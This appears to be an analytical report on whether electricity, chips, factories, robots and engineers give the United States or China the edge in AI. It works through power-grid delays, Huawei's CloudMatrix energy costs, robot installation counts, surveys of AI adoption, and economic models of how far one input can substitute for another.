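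Permits add to the wait, particularly for long power lines, which may cross many states and properties. One line needed the approval of 1,700 landowners. Anthropic has blamed years of delay on a patchwork of slow regulatory processes. AI companies want easier permits, so they have a reason to emphasize the problem, but independent accounts describe similar delays.

### Will power stop the American buildout?

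Some buyers and sellers of AI chips have suggested that electricity could decide the AI race. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cited China's advantage in electricity when he predicted in late 2025 that China would win. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said his company is short of power rather than GPUs, according to the newsletter ruima.

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) makes the most detailed case against this view. American power supply has barely grown for decades, but demand also barely grew until recently, and electricity prices stayed roughly flat after inflation. The slow growth therefore doesn't prove that the United States can't build power plants, since it had little reason to build them for most of that time.

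Epoch's argument is mainly about cost. In a leading AI data centre, the chips cost about ten times as much as the power. If the chips cost $10 billion and the power $1 billion, tripling the price of power would raise the combined bill from $11 billion to $13 billion, or 18%. A company willing to spend $10 billion on chips will probably pay the extra $2 billion rather than wait several years. It can't buy a turbine that nobody has made, but it can outbid another customer for one, and it can pay for power sources that would normally be too expensive.

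#### On-site generation

The quickest option so far has been to put gas turbines next to the data centre. When Elon Musk's xAI opened its Memphis site in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 megawatts. The company installed 422 megawatts of turbines and had a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. According to Works in Progress, 62% of data centres are now considering off-grid power.

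Turbines that can be deployed quickly have sometimes cost over 50% more than those that take longer. They also worsened air pollution in Memphis, where nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in neighbourhoods near the turbines.

Supply is also less certain than Epoch's totals suggest. Epoch estimates that GE Vernova and Siemens alone could make more than 200 GW of gas turbines by 2030. But American customers accounted for only about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens', and many of the turbines will go to ordinary utilities. The EIA's list of planned plants for 2026 includes only 6.3 GW of gas. That list may miss some on-site turbines, but gas capacity would have to grow several times faster to supply most of the 100 GW.

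Solar could add some more. If American developers kept installing 40 GW a year, they would add 200 GW in five years, which Epoch counts as only 40 GW of supply for data centres. Off-grid solar would avoid the queue for grid connections, but a 2 GW solar farm takes up about as much land as Manhattan and needs batteries or gas at night.

#### Flexible demand

Grids have enough power plants and lines to meet demand in the few hours when it is highest, such as hot afternoons when many people use air conditioning. Much of that equipment is idle for most of the year. If a data centre agreed to use less power during peak hours, it could connect to the grid with fewer new plants.

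CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* describes a Duke University study that estimated this slack. If data centres cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, through partial reductions spread over about 85 hours, the existing system would have room for 76 GW of them. A 1% cut would make room for 126 GW. Google has agreed to such arrangements in Indiana and Tennessee.

This is the cheapest option on paper but also the least tested, and Epoch itself worries that nobody has tried it on anything like this scale. Technology companies objected when PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed making such cuts compulsory if too few data centres volunteered. Even if the national estimate of spare capacity is right, a particular site may have no suitable power line nearby.

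#### Building elsewhere

Developers can also spread their data centres out, at home or abroad. The largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, and a single training run could need 10 GW by 2030. To meet that demand, they could link several sites with fibre-optic cable and train one model across them.

Building data centres abroad avoids the American queue, and countries in the Persian Gulf have offered energy and money. But Epoch warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Building abroad also weakens American control of the compute, since another government could cut off the power.

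#### The buildout so far

Epoch concludes that power shortages will delay construction by months, not years. Construction since then has mostly matched this forecast. Since mid-2024, the power capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled about every ten months. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) projects that five large technology companies will raise their capital spending by 75% in 2026, from more than $400 billion, even though bottlenecks are tightening. Companies would be unlikely to spend so much if they expected to lack the power to run their chips.

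Spending doesn't guarantee working data centres, though. OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, and Epoch expects it to have more than 9 GW by 2029. The hardest part of the buildout is still to come, and Ostrovsky says only that supply will "probably" keep up.

Delays of several months would shrink the United States' lead in compute but not end it. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months, so if every new American data centre came online nine months late, the United States would have roughly half the compute it would otherwise have had. If China had no delays and its compute grew just as fast, the United States would go from having seven times China's compute to about three and a half times. A fixed ceiling on American electric power would be much more serious, because the lead would keep shrinking for as long as China kept adding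 chips.

### What China does with the extra power

People in China's AI industry seem to worry much less about electricity. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, toured the industry in 2025 and told Fortune (2025) that people there consider power for data centres a "solved problem". She isn't an energy expert, as she noted, but the national figures are consistent with her account.

China's electricity use is growing by about 5% a year, or roughly 500 TWh. The plants it added in 2025 could generate about twice that increase, so the average plant is running less. According to Yicai, it ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full output in the first ten months of 2026, 214 fewer than a year earlier and about a third of the hours in the period. Goujon and colleagues say most of China's coal plants run well under half the time, so they could supply many more data centres without any new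 plants.

Most of the growth in China's electricity demand comes from outside AI. According to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 23 July 2026* (2026), industry was the main cause of record demand in the summer of 2026. Hot weather and electric vehicles added to it, with vehicle charging using 57% more power than a year earlier. New solar and wind power is also replacing coal, whose share of output fell below half for the first time in early 2026. But some solar and wind power goes unused, which Carbon Brief (2026) says partly explains a rise in China's carbon emissions in early 2026.

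AI uses very little of China's electricity. If China has a tenth of the world's AI compute, its AI data centres would need about 3 GW with American chips, or perhaps 7 or 8 GW with less efficient Chinese ones. Even the higher figure is well under 1% of the country's electricity use. In the United States, AI-focused data centres already use about 2% of the country's electricity, according to Our World in Data.

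The surplus does help China use less efficient chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which links hundreds of its older Ascend 910C chips, needs about 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable Nvidia system for the same amount of computing. An American developer waiting for a grid connection would struggle to get that much extra power, but a Chinese developer can draw it from the grid. Goujon and colleagues expect China to have enough electricity in 2030 to match American compute even with such inefficient chips, if it can make enough of them.

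## How far ahead is China in factories, robots and engineers?

China accounts for about 28% of the world's manufacturing and the United States for about 17%. Chinese factories installed nine times as many industrial robots as American factories did in 2025, and Chinese companies make nearly all of the world's humanoid robots. China also trains far more engineers, but the United States employed more of the best AI researchers at the last full count. Surveys don't show clearly which country's companies use AI more.

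### Why parts suppliers next door matter

The 28% and 17% are World Bank figures for 2024 and measure value added, which is the value of what factories produce minus the cost of the parts and materials they buy. The gap is wider in gross output, which counts sales in full. The economist Richard Baldwin, in *China is the world's sole manufacturing superpower* (2024), put China's share of gross output at 35% in 2020 and the American share at 12%. Gross output counts a motor once when its maker sells it and again as part of the finished robot, which raises the share of a country whose factories buy a lot from one another.

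Neither total is a good direct measure of AI strength, because China's includes a great deal of steel and clothing and America's includes aircraft and medicines. For robots and other new devices, how close parts makers are to product designers matters more. Goujon and colleagues say the concentration of electronics manufacturing in China lets companies there revise their designs quickly and then scale up production.

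A robot's joint contains a motor, a gearbox, sensors and a controller. If the joint overheats in testing, engineers might change the motor, find that the new one needs a larger housing, and then have to change the gearbox too. They can't order the new parts all at once, because each test determines what to change next. Suppose a joint needs ten rounds of changes, each with four days of testing. If a supplier across town delivers each new part in three days, the work takes 70 days. If the parts come from abroad and take three weeks, it takes 250 days. Hiring more engineers wouldn't help much, since they would spend most of the 250 days waiting for parts.

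Robots use many of the same kinds of motors, batteries and cameras as electric cars, drones and phones, so a Chinese robot company can buy parts that those industries have already made cheap. Unitree, one of China's largest humanoid robot makers, sells its R1 model from $4,900 and its G1 from $13,500, according to China Innovation Watch's *China closes the AI model gap*.

China's advantage here is mostly in speed and price. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* says Western companies still dominate many parts of the robot supply chain, including machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. Chinese companies are starting to catch up, and some are advancing quickly in software by using American systems.

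### Nine times as many new robots

The best counts of industrial robots come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, companies in China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, up 20% from 295,000 the year before. American companies installed almost 38,500, up 12%. China accounted for 59% of the world's new robots, about twice its share of manufacturing, while the United States accounted for about 6%, well under half its share.

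Electronics factories in China installed 96,400 robots, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Carmakers installed 78,900, and metal and machinery companies 78,700. Installations in those last two industries grew by about 40% in a year. The IFR expects the Chinese market as a whole to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029.

The gap in working robots is smaller. China had 2,027,200 robots in its factories in 2024, about five times the United States' 393,700, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. Since China is adding robots nine times as fast, that ratio will keep growing. The 2025 installations would bring China's stock to at most 2.4 million of the 5 million worldwide, and fewer if its factories scrapped any old ones.

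#### Robots per worker

The United States has more robots per factory worker than China. China has 166 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 446 in Japan, 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea, according to the latest IFR figures, reposted in *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (Hernández Dalas, 2026). The United States ranks eighth and, with about 13 million factory workers, has roughly 300 robots per 10,000.

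In 2024, the IFR reported a much higher figure for China of 470 robots per 10,000 workers, ahead of Germany and Japan. China's robot stock has grown since then, so the fall must come from a higher count of workers. The old figure implies about 37 million factory workers and the new one about 122 million. The larger number is closer to the whole Chinese manufacturing workforce, including small workshops, so it probably gives a fairer comparison with other countries.

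China has so many robots mainly because it has so many factories. Its low number of robots per worker also suggests that it could use several times as many. If Chinese factories had as many robots per worker as American ones, they would need about 3.7 million, nearly twice what they had in 2024.

#### Who makes them

Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000, or 55%, of the robots installed in China in 2025. Their share fell from 57% in 2024 because foreign companies' installations grew faster.

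The Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026) nonetheless calls China a secondary player and says Japanese and European companies have about 85% of the market for traditional industrial robots. That can't be a share of the IFR's count, because the 195,000 Chinese robots installed in China alone are about a third of the world total. The foundation must be using a narrower definition of a robot or counting revenue instead of units. If it is counting revenue, the two figures are fairly consistent, since Chinese companies are stronger in cheaper, more flexible models and weaker in expensive ones. China uses and makes the most industrial robots, while Japanese and European companies lead in high-end models.

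The United States has no comparable robot industry. *The U.S. Humanoid Robot Industry Is Falling Behind* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls the country an "also-ran" in making the machines it invented. But American factories can buy from Japanese, German and Swiss companies, so the United States depends on allies for robots, much as it depends on Taiwan for chipmaking.

Most industrial robots also use little AI. MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, describes most robots in Chinese factories as fixed machines that do a single job, such as assembly or sorting. They follow programmed movements, as robots did before modern AI existed. A lead in industrial robots is therefore a lead in automation. It may become a lead in AI if companies can fit the machines with better software.

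### Humanoids: many shipped, few at work

Humanoid robots, which have arms and usually legs, are meant to do many jobs in places built for people. China made 12,800 of them in 2025, about 90% of the world total, according to MERICS. Unitree, with 5,500, and its Shanghai rival AgiBot, with 5,168, accounted for most of these, based on ITIF's figures for the two companies.

Manufacturers worldwide shipped about 19,100 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, and Chinese companies made more than 97% of them, according to OODA Loop's *China Humanoid Makers Hold 97% of Global Shipments, Report Says*. Smart Analytics Global, the research firm that produced those figures, expects shipments of about 60,000 for the whole year. That would be only a sixth of the number of industrial robots China installed in 2025.

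Nobody publishes a count of humanoid robots doing work that a company would otherwise pay a person to do. MERICS says the 2025 machines went mainly to training centres, research laboratories, logistics companies and factories. Those in the training centres and laboratories are used for research or to produce data, and some of those in factories are on trial. So probably only a small part of the total regularly does work that would replace a paid worker's.

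One reason is that humanoid robots are slow. MERICS cites an estimate that those in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". That might still be good enough, since a robot that works at half a person's pace for 17 hours does about as much as a person does in an eight-and-a-half-hour shift. But if someone has to steer it the whole time, it saves no labour. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi's *Embodied AI* (2025), a study of China's investment in robots, found that neither China nor the West had built the fully autonomous machines that some researchers hope for.

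China's lead in humanoid robots is in production and price. A better American control system could still make some American robots more useful than a larger number of Chinese ones, but its developer would need hardware to run it on.

### What working robots add to the data

Language models learned from text that was already on the internet. Robots have no similar source of data, because a video of someone folding a shirt doesn't record how hard each finger pressed. Developers have to produce much of the training data themselves, often by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while it records camera images and its joint movements. A model then learns from these recordings to produce similar movements in similar scenes.

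AgiBot has about 100 teleoperated humanoid robots that run for up to 17 hours a day, according to China Innovation Watch. That comes to as many as 1,700 hours of recordings a day, or about 600,000 a year. Each hour of recording requires a robot and at least an hour of someone's time, so cheap robots and lower wages both help China.

*Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes how using AI in Chinese factories and robots can help improve that AI. This is plausible for humanoids and delivery robots, which constantly encounter new situations. It works less well for most of China's 2 million industrial robots, because a welding arm that repeats one movement thousands of times a day produces very little new training data after the first few repetitions. China's lead in useful robot data is therefore probably much smaller than its lead in robots.

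### Do Chinese companies use AI more?

CSIS compares three sets of figures on AI use in the two countries. China leads in one, the United States leads in another, and the two are level in the third. Surveys that cover only one country make the comparison less clear. The table includes American surveys from Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* and NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, and a Chinese figure from China Innovation Watch.

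| Figures from | Who they cover | What counts as use | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | 1,600 decision-makers worldwide | The organisation uses generative AI | 65% | 83% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations in each region | The organisation uses AI | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | People of working age | The person uses AI | 26.3% | 15.4% |
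| US Census Bureau, December 2025 to May 2026 | A nationally representative sample of businesses | The business used AI in the past two weeks | 17–20% | – |
| Central banks and a university, November 2025 to January 2026 | Nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries | The business uses AI | About 70% (with Britain, Germany and Australia) | – |
| IDC, 2025 | Industrial companies | The company uses AI or agents | – | 47.5% |

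The two American business surveys differ by a factor of nearly four, even though they cover some of the same months. This gap is larger than any between the two countries in the table. One reason is that the Census Bureau counts a two-person shop and a car company as one business each, and small businesses use AI less. Another is that a chief executive may answer yes because someone in the company uses a chatbot. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) describes a third survey of Americans, in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in late 2025.

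China has no comparable public survey, and its best-known figure is hard to believe. IDC, a market research firm, found that AI use in Chinese industrial companies rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. China Innovation Watch says the jump needs scrutiny and reports that China's planning agency was already quoting the 2025 figure in August of that year, so it can't cover the whole year.

*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a compulsory Census survey of about 28,500 American factories, 22.8% of which reported any use of AI. That figure is from 2021, before ChatGPT, so it can't show whether American factories are now behind Chinese ones.

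Other Chinese evidence draws heavily on very large companies. The *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* covers just over 100 executives in mainland China and Hong Kong, 44% of whom work for firms with more than 5,000 employees. Most planned to increase their AI budgets, although their results so far had been uneven. Managers in the four-country survey reported little effect on employment or productivity.

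Microsoft's estimate suggests that a larger share of people use AI in the United States than in China. China would still have more users because its population is much larger. CSIS calculates that there are about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States.

### What 1,181 AI developers build

In August 2026, the American think tank RAND published a comparison of 1,181 Chinese and US companies that develop AI. RAND built a database of the companies and didn't question them, although headlines called the comparison a survey, including *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026), which reprints part of it. The results show what the two countries' AI developers make, but don't measure how many ordinary companies use AI.

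RAND began with 26,629 organisations that had employed machine learning engineers, published AI research, held AI patents or appeared in rankings. It kept for-profit companies that had their headquarters in the United States or China and showed direct evidence of developing their own AI. That left 743 American and 438 Chinese companies. AI search agents then collected facts about each one from public sources, according to 刘's *美智库* (2026), a Chinese version of the report. RAND's staff checked a random sample of 25 companies by hand and dropped the categories in which they often disagreed with the AI.

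The companies in the two countries use similar methods. About 19% in each develop foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many uses. Their products differ much more, with 61% of the American companies selling only software, compared with 26% of the Chinese ones. Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026) gives the shares for several kinds of robot. Multiplying those shares by the size of each group gives the number of companies in the table below.

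| Developers working on | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 2% (about 15 companies) | 12% (about 53) |
| Ground and four-legged robots | 16% (about 119) | 24% (about 105) |
| Self-driving vehicles | 7% (about 52) | 14% (about 61) |
| AI for manufacturing | 15% (about 111) | 30% (about 131) |
| AI for healthcare and life sciences | 28% (about 208) | 17% (about 74) |

Chinese developers are much more likely than American ones to work on physical products. But the two countries have similar numbers of companies in every physical category except humanoids, and the United States has slightly more working on ground robots. China looks further ahead in percentages because the database has fewer Chinese companies in total.

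RAND probably also misses more Chinese developers than American ones. It relied mainly on sources in English, and many Chinese developers belong to power companies, banks or state enterprises that publish little about their work. More than half of the Chinese developers are part of a larger group whose main business is something else, compared with 29% of the American ones. A carmaker that builds AI for its own assembly lines may be easy to overlook, and it can use its models without having to find a customer.

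### China's "AI Plus" targets

In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan to bring AI into six areas, including industry, scientific research, public services and government. The plan sets targets for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications: above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Goujon and colleagues give 2029 as the date for the second target, and call both targets vague and hard to quantify.

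The main difficulty is that the plan doesn't say what the percentage measures. It could be the share of people who own a device with AI in it, the share of companies that use an agent, or the share of tasks that AI performs. If most people in a city have a phone with a built-in assistant but few of its factories use AI for anything important, officials could report either that the city has met the target or that it is far behind. The plan also doesn't set a minimum for how often people must use a product. Local officials who want to show progress have good reason to choose the measure that is easiest to meet, so reports that China has reached 70% in 2027 won't mean much unless they define the percentage.

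The plan can still change what companies do, because it tells local governments and state-owned companies what to spend money on. The IFR says China's new five-year plan, which runs to 2030, similarly directs AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main source of growth. Such plans appear to have limits, though. Beijing has also promoted unconventional AI designs, such as chips modelled on the brain, but in the RAND data Chinese companies are no more likely than American ones to work on them.

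### Three ways to count engineers

China trains far more people in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) than the United States. *The Global Distribution of STEM Graduates* (Oliss, McFaul and Riddick, 2023) counted 3.57 million STEM graduates in China in 2020 and 820,000 in the United States. China has about four times as many people, so the two countries train about the same number per head. *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues, 2021) projected that by 2025 China would produce 77,000 STEM PhD graduates a year and the United States 40,000. Only about 23,000 of the American total would be US citizens or permanent residents.

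Many of these graduates will do work that AI depends on, such as designing motors, running production lines or connecting power stations, though most will never train an AI model. JPMorganChase counts a "deep bench" of AI engineers among China's main strengths.

The best-known count of top AI researchers is the *Global AI Talent Tracker* by the think tank MacroPolo. It treated people who had papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, and those whose papers the organisers chose for talks as roughly the top 2%. It defined a researcher's country of origin as the country where they earned their first degree.

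| Measure, 2022 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20%: where they come from | 18% | 47% |
| Top 20%: where they work | 42% | 28% |
| Top 2%: where they come from | 28% | 26% |
| Top 2%: where they work | 57% | 12% |

Far more of the top 20% of researchers came from China than from the United States, while the two countries were about even in the top 2%. More researchers in both groups worked in the United States than in China, and the American lead was much larger in the top 2%. Much of the American lead therefore came from people who had moved there, many of them from China.

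The American lead had been shrinking quickly. In 2019, 59% of the top 20% worked in the United States and 11% in China. If the change continued at the same pace after 2022, China would have overtaken the United States in that group in 2024. In the top 2%, the American lead was large enough that it has probably lasted longer. Conference papers may miss many people who matter most, because the leading American companies have become more secretive. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI no longer disclose how much data they train their latest models on or how long training takes.

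### Who still moves to America

The United States has become less able to attract AI talent, according to Stanford's AI Index for 2026, as reported by the technology news site MeriTalk. The Index found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there had fallen by 89% since 2017, with a fall of 80% in the last year alone. That means that for every 100 who came in 2017, about 55 came in the year before the last count and 11 in the last. The latest drop may be partly an error, since recent moves can take a while to show up in the data, but the number had already fallen by about 45% before then.

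Most leading Chinese AI researchers who had already moved to the United States have stayed. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment traced 100 who had worked at American universities or companies in 2019 and found that 87 still did. These researchers had built careers in the United States before ChatGPT and the latest visa restrictions, so younger researchers may choose differently.

Many younger Chinese AI researchers may never leave China. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of about 200 researchers behind DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China. One laboratory isn't a fair sample of the country, but DeepSeek is among China's best, and American universities and companies never had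 a chance to retain most of the people who built its models.

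## Can plenty of one input make up for a shortage of another?

It depends on the inputs. China's spare electricity can make up for inefficient chips, but not for having too few chips. The United States can spend money to get more electricity, though this takes time. Better algorithms reduce the need for compute, but both countries usually end up with them. AI could also change how much each input matters, probably helping the country with the most compute at first and the country with the most factories later.

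### Three rules for combining inputs

Economists call two inputs substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other, as gas power does for coal power. Complements are of little use without each other, like a chip and the electricity it runs on. Most pairs are somewhere in between.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Country A has 7 units of compute and 1 unit of industrial capacity, while country B has 1.5 and 3. There are at least three reasonable ways to turn these numbers into a single score:

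- The average treats the inputs as perfect substitutes, so a country can replace a lost unit of one with a unit of the other. A scores 4 and B scores 2.25.
- The geometric mean multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root. A country can still make up for a shortage, but it needs more and more of the plentiful input to do so. A scores 2.65 and B scores 2.12.
- The minimum treats the inputs as perfect complements and counts only the scarcer one. A scores 1 and B scores 1.5.

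So A leads by the average and the geometric mean, and B leads by the minimum, though neither country has gained or lost anything.

All three rules are cases of one formula, which economists call a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·M^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the score, C is compute and M is industrial capacity. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute, which is one half in the example. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to industrial capacity, a producer trying to keep costs down will use about σ% more compute per unit of industrial capacity. Economists usually call inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if below 1.

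| Elasticity (σ) | Rule | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Average | 4 | 2.25 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 2.65 | 2.12 |
| 0.5 | Harmonic mean | 1.75 | 2 |
| 0 | Minimum | 1 | 1.5 |

B overtakes A when σ falls below about 0.64. B therefore leads only if the two inputs are fairly hard to substitute for each other, though they don't have to be perfect complements.

ARI's claim that AI is only as strong as its weakest input is the minimum rule, and the rule's result depends on the units used for each input. Suppose one unit of industrial capacity can support two units of compute. A then has enough industry for 2 units of compute, while B has enough for 6 but only 1.5 units of compute to use, so A leads by 2 to 1.5. Engineers can apply the rule to chips and power because they know how much electricity a chip needs, but nobody knows how many factories a country needs for each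 unit of compute.

Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, simulated the Chinese and American economies, modelling output as a weighted geometric mean of labour and capital. They found that China could catch up with the United States or even partly overtake it. But they counted AI agents by the number of people who use AI, which gave China about 150 million agents at the start and the United States 45 million. How much work agents can do depends heavily on compute, so much of the result may be due to counting them this way.

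### Electricity for chip quality

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the clearest real case of one input standing in for another, making up for weak chips by using many of them and a lot of electricity. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, estimate that each of its Ascend 910C chips has about a third of the performance of each chip in Nvidia's comparable GB200 NVL72. But Huawei connects 384 chips with optical cables, while Nvidia's system has 72. The figures below are from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

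| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Computing speed (petaflops, 16-bit) | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| High-bandwidth memory (terabytes) | 13.8 | 49.2 | 3.6 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 145 | 559 | 3.9 |

Patel and colleagues put the power ratio slightly higher, at 4.1, and the figure of 2.5 times as much energy for the same computing comes from that ratio.

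Besides more electricity, CloudMatrix needs about three times as many chips and twice as much high-bandwidth memory, the part Huawei is shortest of, for the same amount of computing. Much of the hardware wasn't Chinese. The memory was mostly South Korean, and Patel and colleagues report that every Ascend 910B and 910C that outside investigators had obtained contained silicon made by TSMC. So although Huawei can build a powerful system out of weaker chips, CloudMatrix doesn't show that China can make enough of those chips by itself.

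#### How far China's power would go

Goujon and colleagues estimate that in 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres, more than twice the capacity they project for the United States. They count only electricity left over after normal growth in other demand and costing no more than $80 per megawatt-hour. Because Chinese hardware needs 2.5 times as much energy for the same computing, 280 GW in China would support about as much computing as 110 GW with American equipment. They think this would still be enough to match American compute.

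This conclusion depends on the ratio staying near 2.5. If the United States has 100 GW of AI data centres in 2030, as in one forecast from the section on electricity, China could match it only if the ratio were 2.8 or less. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by about 40% a year. If American hardware kept up that pace for five years and Chinese hardware improved by 30% a year, the ratio would rise to 3.6, and China's 280 GW would be equivalent to only 77 GW of American capacity.

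The ratio could grow faster than that. Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much per megawatt as the Blackwell generation used in the CloudMatrix comparison. That figure may hold only for some kinds of work, and American data centres will still have many older chips in 2030. Huawei's next chips look only slightly better per megawatt by one measure, or even worse. Epoch AI estimates that the buildings due to be running at Huawei's Horinger site by the end of 2026 provide about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A building planned for 2028, with the newer Ascend 950DT, would add only about 270 per megawatt, though this measure ignores the new chip's faster memory.

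#### The missing chips

A bigger problem is that China doesn't have the chips to use so much power. At CloudMatrix's power use, 280 GW would run about 190 million Ascend 910C chips, but Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2026. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei's annual output would need less than 40 GW at Horinger's current efficiency.

Plentiful electricity can largely make up for inefficient chips, but it does very little to make up for a shortage of chips. Once a data centre has enough power to run all its chips, more electricity adds no compute.

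Inefficient chips also raise electricity costs, which local governments have partly covered. Wccftech, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese chips were 30% to 50% less energy-efficient than Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips. A chip that is 50% less efficient uses twice the electricity for the same work, so halving the bill would cancel out the extra cost.

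#### Some work splits up better than other work

Adding chips helps most when they don't have to exchange much data. Huawei plans to sell systems of 8,192 chips, but Epoch AI says Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection at that size. Data going from one end of the system to the other has to pass through shared links, which can become congested. Software can reduce the congestion by assigning the tasks that exchange the most data to chips that are close together.

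This is easier for some models than others. A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text to only a few of its many parts, called experts. Huawei can spread the experts over many chips, and most of the messages between chips are tiny, so slower links matter less.

Running a finished model is generally easier to arrange this way than training one. DeepSeek plans to use its 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode (2026). SemiAnalysis says that an earlier, failed attempt to train on Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. Training on Chinese chips is still possible. VNET says its campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, handles work related to training. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that the site has 123,000 H100-equivalents, mostly or entirely from Huawei chips, and says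 ByteDance may be the user.

### Algorithms and engineers for compute

A developer short of chips can try to get more out of each one. SemiAnalysis reports that Chinese companies have done this by processing many users' requests together in large batches, and by using separate groups of chips for reading a prompt and for writing the answer. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes growing use of open-weight models designed to need less compute.

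If a better algorithm halves the calculations a task needs, the same chips can do twice as many tasks. But to cancel out an American lead of seven to one, Chinese algorithms would have to be seven times as efficient as American ones, and stay that way. This is unlikely while Chinese laboratories publish so many of their models, because American engineers can study them. Epoch AI also points out that algorithms that need less fast memory would help Nvidia as well as Huawei, since both are short of it.

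China has many engineers who could look for better algorithms. How much they can find with limited compute depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. A careful researcher might settle a question with a few small tests instead of a hundred large ones. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them at full size.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest the two are substitutes. With this approach, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make compute and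 researchers easy to swap.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis with a different input, the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that each company could afford. They did this because frontier models have grown, so a realistic experiment now takes more compute than it used to. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically no different from zero, the value at which researchers and experiments are perfect complements.

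If the estimate of 2.58 is right, a country with more researchers can make up for having fewer chips. If the true value is near zero, most of the extra researchers would be waiting for their turn on the computers. The data can't show which is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong.

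*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also calls these findings inconclusive. It proposes that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Until someone does this, it's hard to say how much China's engineers make up for its shortage of chips.

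### Money for power

The United States has a better chance of solving its power shortage with money, because power costs much less than chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data centre capacity in 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its capacity would multiply by about 2.5 each year.

This is a company forecast. Money also can't speed everything up. Goujon and colleagues expect the American grid delays to last through 2030. They think that after that, investment in advanced nuclear, geothermal and storage could pay off, and Japanese and South Korean factories could ease the shortage of grid equipment. So capital is a weak substitute for power over a few months, though it becomes a much better one over ten years.

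Export controls make it harder for China to buy compute. It can instead fund a domestic chip industry, but building one takes much longer than building a gas plant.

### What happens when AI does the research?

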